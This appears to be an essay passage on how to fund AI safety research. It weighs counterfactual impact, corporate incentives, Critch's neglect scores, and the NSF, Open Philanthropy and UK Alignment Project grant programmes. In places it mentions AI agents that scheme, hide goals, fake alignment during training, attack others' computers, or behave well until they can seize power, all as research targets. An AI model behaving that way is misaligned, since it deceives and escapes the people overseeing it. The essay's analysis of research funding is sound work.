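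Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would not show that near-term safety work fails to reduce long-run risk. If talk of extinction did draw money away from work on discrimination or privacy, the people harmed by discrimination and privacy violations would be worse off and would have a strong complaint. But a donor who wanted to know whether a better anomaly detector makes an AI takeover less likely would still need evidence about the detector.

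## Who pays, and would the work be done anyway?

A grant lowers long-run risk only if it changes what people do. If a company would have paid for the same research a month later, the grant has only brought the research forward by a month. In the formula c × (r × g × t − s), the bracketed part is the net reduction in risk, and c is the chance that nobody else would have done the work. Their product is the work's counterfactual value. The fifth premise of the inference is that c is not close to zero.

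The more useful of two projects can be the worse one to fund if it would probably be done anyway. Suppose a better monitor for AI agents would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but there is a 95% chance that a company would develop it without a grant. Funding the monitor then lowers the risk by an expected 0.0005 percentage points. A theoretical project might lower the risk by only 0.002 percentage points but have an 80% chance of never happening without a grant. Funding that project lowers the risk by an expected 0.0016 percentage points, about three times as much.

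The company might also do the work without the grant, but later. If it would have built the monitor in two years, the grant provides it two years early. That matters a great deal if dangerous systems arrive in those two years or if other research has to wait for the monitor. Otherwise, it matters little.

Donors with purely near-term aims face the same question, since paying for a filter that an eye clinic was about to buy protects no extra patients. The question is harder for long-run funders, because work with a strong near-term justification tends to attract other funding.

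### The product-safety objection

Many people who fear superintelligence reasonably decide that alignment is the most important problem and, because nobody can practise on a superintelligence, practise on existing language models. They end up attacking, testing and monitoring commercial products, much as a company's own safety staff do before a launch. Critics call this product safety. They agree it is useful, but think charities shouldn't pay for it with money meant to prevent extinction, because AI companies have to do it to sell their products.

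The market for such testing is large. Dina (2026) reports in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* that Alice, which stress-tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, had raised $140 million from investors. Investors put in that much only if they expect AI companies to keep paying for tests.

The objection that companies would do this work anyway is strongest for faults that customers notice. An assistant that deletes a customer's files will lose sales, and its maker needs no grant to fix it. But if a model does something terrible once in a billion conversations, almost no customer will ever see it happen. Companies still have some reason to look for such a fault, but complaints and lost sales will be much less help in finding it.

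### What companies leave undone

Companies also do too little research when the results would help everyone. Suppose a test for hidden goals would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $40 million, but none of them has a financial reason to pay for the test alone, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to publish it. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a good subject for government-funded academic research. They are academics, who often depend on such funding, so they had an interest in saying this, but the general argument about shared benefits is standard in economics.

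Companies can get round this by pooling their money, and to some extent they do. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 outside projects that shared more than $5 million, including one at Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Individual companies make smaller offers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers as much as $50,000 each to study the safety of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The company pays in credits for its own Tinker service, so the grants also bring it users. These sums reduce the shortfall, but they are small for an industry in which single companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

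A company's financial incentives are also far too weak where extinction is concerned, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone with its next model, its expected financial loss is $100 million, so on purely financial grounds it should pay no more than that to remove the danger. With eight billion people alive, the same danger amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so the company would pay at most $125 to prevent each one. The people who run the company would die too, and many of them say they worry about this, so they may well spend more than the finances alone would justify.

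Independent checks are another gap. A developer can test its own models more easily than anyone else, but outsiders have good reason to doubt a favourable result. Hiring a testing firm only partly solves this, since a client who dislikes the findings can choose a more lenient firm next time. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report carried weight because they came from outside the company. Charity funding for an outside test may therefore be useful even if the developer has already run the same test, as long as the developer gives the testers enough access.

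Some safety work has no commercial use. A proof that a popular alignment method must fail on superintelligence would be very valuable to humanity, but no company could sell it, and a company that relied on the method might not want to know about it.

These replies support grants for work on current models only when the money pays for results that researchers will publish, testers who don't depend on the developer's goodwill, or work on questions that no customer is asking. A charity that paid a contractor to run confidential tests before a product launch would be buying none of these.

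### What Critch expected the market to solve

Critch scored ten research fields and gave robustness only 1 out of 10, partly because he expected companies to work on it for commercial reasons. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about whether they were robust. He also expected companies to work on getting one AI system to do what one user wants, because it is so profitable. He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem.

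He thought transparency was not yet profitable but would become so. In 2020 he saw no companies advertising for "transparency engineers", but he told researchers that those who entered the field then would be in high demand ten years later. He hoped fairness and accountability would become profitable in the same period.

Critch most feared the problems that no customer would ever pay to solve, such as getting AI systems from rival companies or countries to cooperate. He compared them to the case of a patient who sees a neurologist and then gets a huge bill because nobody had cleared the visit with the insurer. The patient, the doctor, the office staff and the insurer could each have prevented this, and none of them wanted it, but preventing it was nobody's job in particular. Critch thinks humanity could die of something similar. A company will work hard to keep its own system from failing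 because the public would be very angry with it, but if a failure arises from how three industries interact, the public may have nobody to blame.

Critch also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030, with 10 for the most neglected. The table shows six of the ten fields, with his scores for how much each would help humanity survive.

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
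|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Multiplying Critch's helpfulness scores by his neglect scores gives a rough idea of where extra money would help most, although he didn't do this himself and his neglect scores aren't probabilities. Interpretability gets 48 in 2020, second only to accountability at 56. On his forecast for 2030 it falls to 16, below agent foundations at 21, although he thought agent foundations less than half as helpful. So a field can become a poor choice for a charity as it becomes less neglected, even if it remains just as important.

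Interpretability seems to have followed this path faster than he expected. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability teams, and Anthropic uses the results to monitor its products. An outside grant for that kind of monitoring probably adds much less than it would have in 2020. But both teams have given lower priority to complete explanations of neural networks, so a funder who still thinks they are worth pursuing now has a better reason to pay for that work.

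Critch's forecast is less convincing about how well companies would do the work they had reason to do. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to stop its models from attacking strangers' computers, but before the incidents of 2026 it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution. An incentive gets people working on a problem, but it doesn't ensure that they think of the right test in time. An outsider who had thought of that test in 2025 would have done something useful, even though the field was not neglected.

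Critch suggested that someone who wanted to understand robustness could get a job making robust software while thinking about society. This would also help funders, because the company would pay the salary.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, invited proposals for a programme on the safety of systems with machine-learning parts. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year, each of up to $1.5 million (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy.

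Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, under its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". So one of the largest funders of work on AI catastrophe was paying for the research for long-run reasons, but NSF, a government agency, managed the reviews and chose what to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe and read the reviewers' comments.

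Applicants had to describe, in plain English, a safety guarantee for the whole system. For a self-driving car, for example, the guarantee would have to cover the car's behaviour on the road, not just whether the camera software usually recognises pedestrians. Applicants also had to list the assumptions about the environment that the guarantee depended on, explain how they would determine how far the guarantee held, and test their methods rigorously. For the larger awards, they had to experiment on an actual system.

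NSF never mentioned human extinction or loss of control over AI in its call. It came closest in a list of failures that people might not notice, which includes AI systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". That phrase could describe a robot vacuum cleaner that spills dirt to clean it up, or a superintelligence with the wrong goal. NSF also wanted better ways to inspect what models have learned, in case they behave in ways that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Such methods would be useful against a deceptive system, but just as useful for a medical program that had learned a misleading shortcut.

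The NSF programme excluded two kinds of proposal that matter for the long-run case. The first was research that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks, such as higher accuracy, which is a sensible exclusion for a funder worried about spillover. The second was research on securing systems against adversaries. This may have been a practical decision, since NSF has other programmes for computer security. But a hostile AI is an adversary, and a guarantee against bad weather or unfamiliar roads provides little assurance about a system that is looking for a way round it.

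### The first eleven awards

NSF announced 11 first-round awards totaling $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. The table sorts them by the reason that best supports each one, judging from NSF's short descriptions.

| Universities | What the project studies | Reason that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | A supervisor that watches self-driving cars and home robots and steps in when necessary | Near-term |
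| Virginia | Rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail | Near-term |
| Illinois and South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Near-term |
| Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta | Safety assessments for autonomous systems | Near-term |
| Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Power systems during rare or unexpected events | Near-term, and possibly accumulative risk |
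| Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | Near-term, with long-run value if it transfers |
| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error | Near-term, with long-run value if it transfers |
| Pennsylvania | Trial-and-error learning with precise safety constraints | Near-term, with long-run value if it transfers |
| Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Balancing risk against learning in unknown environments | Near-term, with long-run value if it transfers |
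| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT | Both |
| UCLA and Illinois | Assessing and limiting what generative AI programs produce | Both |

All eleven can be justified to taxpayers on near-term grounds alone, as one would hope of a government agency. Long-run risk adds little to the case for the work on cars and robots. Car makers also have strong reasons to find out when their software crashes, so c is probably low for much of this work.

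The case for long-run catastrophic risk gives more support to the power-grid project. A cyberattack on power supplies sets off Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse, so a grid that copes well with rare events might help prevent it. But the project studies unexpected conditions, and NSF had excluded research on attackers.

Harvard's project, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", is the only one of the eleven with the long term in its title. The researchers planned to develop ways of deploying AI with mathematical assurances that it won't stray from its intended behaviour. Near-term and long-run reasons could both plausibly support that aim, because today's agents descend much more directly from the language models of 2023 than from any car. Whether the work helps in the long run depends on whether the assurances still hold for a model that can recognise the checks and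 plan around them. The UCLA and Illinois project faces the same difficulty, but its near-term reason is at least as strong, because its researchers also promised to reduce bias and align AI with human values.

### What the $5 million may have added

How much research Open Philanthropy's grant added depends on what NSF would have done without it. If NSF would have spent $15 million on the same programme anyway, the grant added $5 million of research. If the partnership persuaded NSF to start the programme, the grant also brought in $15 million that NSF would have spent on other science. If NSF would have spent the full $20 million itself, the grant added nothing to this field and in effect paid for something else in NSF's budget.

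Suppose that all the awards were the same size, that the second round resembled the first, and that only the two generative AI projects are relevant to long-run risk. If the programme wouldn't have existed without the partnership, Open Philanthropy got about $3.6 million of relevant research for its $5 million. If NSF would have spent its own $15 million anyway, Open Philanthropy got about $0.9 million. Counting the four projects on general methods as well would triple both figures. The grant could therefore have been a bargain or a poor use of the money. Open Philanthropy's announcement doesn't include an estimate.

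The best defence of the grant is that Open Philanthropy was building an academic field. NSF said it wanted to create a community of researchers, asked for general methods that go beyond particular problems, and required the winners to meet every year. Professors who win NSF money train students, and some of those students will later work on far more capable systems. Many academics in 2023 would have ignored a call for proposals about human extinction, and a government agency could reach them more easily than a charity with unusual opinions could.

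This defence needs evidence that the researchers moved closer to the problems that worried Open Philanthropy. NSF made a second round of awards in 2024, and the winners met in February 2025 at the University of Pennsylvania. The university's robotics laboratory had a part in two of the first awards (Mallon 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Alur and colleagues, who organised the meeting and led its discussions, write that most of the winners came from control theory, formal methods and the study of machines that combine software with physical parts, so they invited many people who work on machine-learning theory and language models.

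The discussions went well beyond NSF's call. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded two years before. It considered AI agents that use tools, groups of agents that persuade one another of errors, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length before answering. The participants didn't agree on what safety means. Their definitions ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen", and some mentioned "avoiding catastrophic failures". Most of their examples of harm were smaller, such as a robot that spills water in the house of someone who needs care.

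So a community did form and take an interest in the kind of AI that people fear, which gives the field-building defence some support. However, much of the new interest came from guests, and the release of ChatGPT would have drawn many of these researchers towards language models without Open Philanthropy's help. Some of the work also kept its original focus. One award under the same partnership, listed in the grants database GrantEngine, runs until July 2027 and funds researchers who will test their methods on small self-driving cars. NSF has since archived the programme. A better test would be to follow the prizewinners and their students for several years and count how many take up problems such as deception, compared with similar researchers who applied and didn't win.

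### Funders who begin with the long-run case

Christiano set much narrower criteria for his own fund in *AI alignment topics*. He asks for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He limits the funding to existential risk from AI whose unintended effects permanently change the course of society. He excludes work on short-term problems and work on AI that is dangerous because it interacts with another dangerous technology, which would rule out most research on AI-designed plagues. He expected to support mainly topics outside usual machine learning research, or people with unusual backgrounds, but he wouldn't reject a project just for being traditional.

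Christiano's list includes robustness, as NSF's call did, but the standard is different. NSF thought it might be impossible to prove a system safe for every possible input, and was willing to accept guarantees based on realistic and suitably pessimistic conditions. Christiano asks whether learning systems can have guarantees for the worst case. NSF's standard would satisfy a car maker, but someone who fears a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power needs Christiano's, because that chance may come only once and may not resemble any of the test conditions.

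He also lists arguments for why some approaches to alignment won't work, and ways to understand a model's internal behaviour that would scale to very powerful systems. Few companies would pay for the arguments, so c is high. But neglect is only one factor in the formula. People may neglect a question because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and funding work on a hopeless problem removes no risk, even if nobody would have done the work otherwise. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how trainees at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) assess possible grants for tractability as well as importance and neglectedness.

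By 2025 the same funder, Open Philanthropy, was requesting research much closer to its long-run concerns than NSF's programme had been. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of about $50,000 to $5 million. NSF had planned to spend half that total over two years. The call's two stated motivations were to develop safety techniques for AI agents with nearly human abilities, which might acquire goals that conflict with their users', and to find techniques that could still work on superintelligence. Applicants might have to explain how their proposals related to these motivations.

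The first of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's call is adversarial machine learning, which NSF had excluded. In this work, one team tries to make a system safe and another tries to break it. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training and ways to estimate the probability of very rare misbehaviour. It set a high bar for three others, including "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

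This is a surprising choice for a funder who cares about neglect, since hardly any company would pay for a moonshot. It may reflect doubts that such proposals would succeed, and Open Philanthropy said that its list favoured areas its own staff knew well. The favourites carry the opposite risk, that companies might do the work anyway. Companies also want to know how users get round their safeguards, and some of that research is product safety. Open Philanthropy partly dealt with this by asking for inputs that make an agent competently pursue a forbidden goal, which is closer to the long-run danger than getting a chatbot to swear.

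Coefficient Giving now has a separate call for AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says that the funder expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on it. Because this money is separate, the funder can judge a health project by its health benefits, without anyone having to argue that it also prevents extinction.

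### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute started its own fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund has since grown from £15 million to £27 million, an increase that Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) says was announced in February 2026. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives this reason for the fund: "methods that work for today's models may not hold up tomorrow". The government's notice for UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security even when they are trying to, and how to design systems that don't try. These correspond closely to oversight and technical alignment.

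Several of the grants went to people whom AI companies would probably not have hired for this work. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI, including whether developers should make a system forget some of what it has learned about its users. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language. A third project, at Stanford, aims to make the results of training more predictable. Its researchers will also test whether a change to the method makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies would be willing to pay for the work themselves, and Christiano would ask whether it had advanced safety more than it advanced AI.

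OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the fund, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it. A joint fund is one solution to the problem of shared benefits, because each contributor pays only part of the cost and the institute chooses the projects. But it also makes it harder to tell whether a charity that joins is adding to the fund or paying a share that a company would otherwise have covered.

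All these sums are small compared with the commercial market. Alice alone raised more in one round than NSF's programme, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Alignment Project together planned or offered. The comparison is rough, because investors expect a return and the money will pay for sales staff as well as tests, but it suggests that a charity can't add much by doing what Alice does.

Neglect can also change within months. The UK AI Security Institute had expected to open another funding round in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had been counting on a second round lost a possible source of money, so c rose for any other funder who took them on.

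Funders mostly guess at c, but they could estimate it by following up with unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project. More than 800 teams applied, and the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Someone could ask the other 41 shortlisted teams two years later what they did. If 30 had carried out much the same project with other money, c for work of this kind would be about 27% (11 of 41). That might be a little too high for the funded teams, because stronger proposals are more likely to find another backer. It might be too low if the 30 teams took money that other safety projects would have received. The estimate would still be better than a guess, and the survey would cost very little compared with £27 million.
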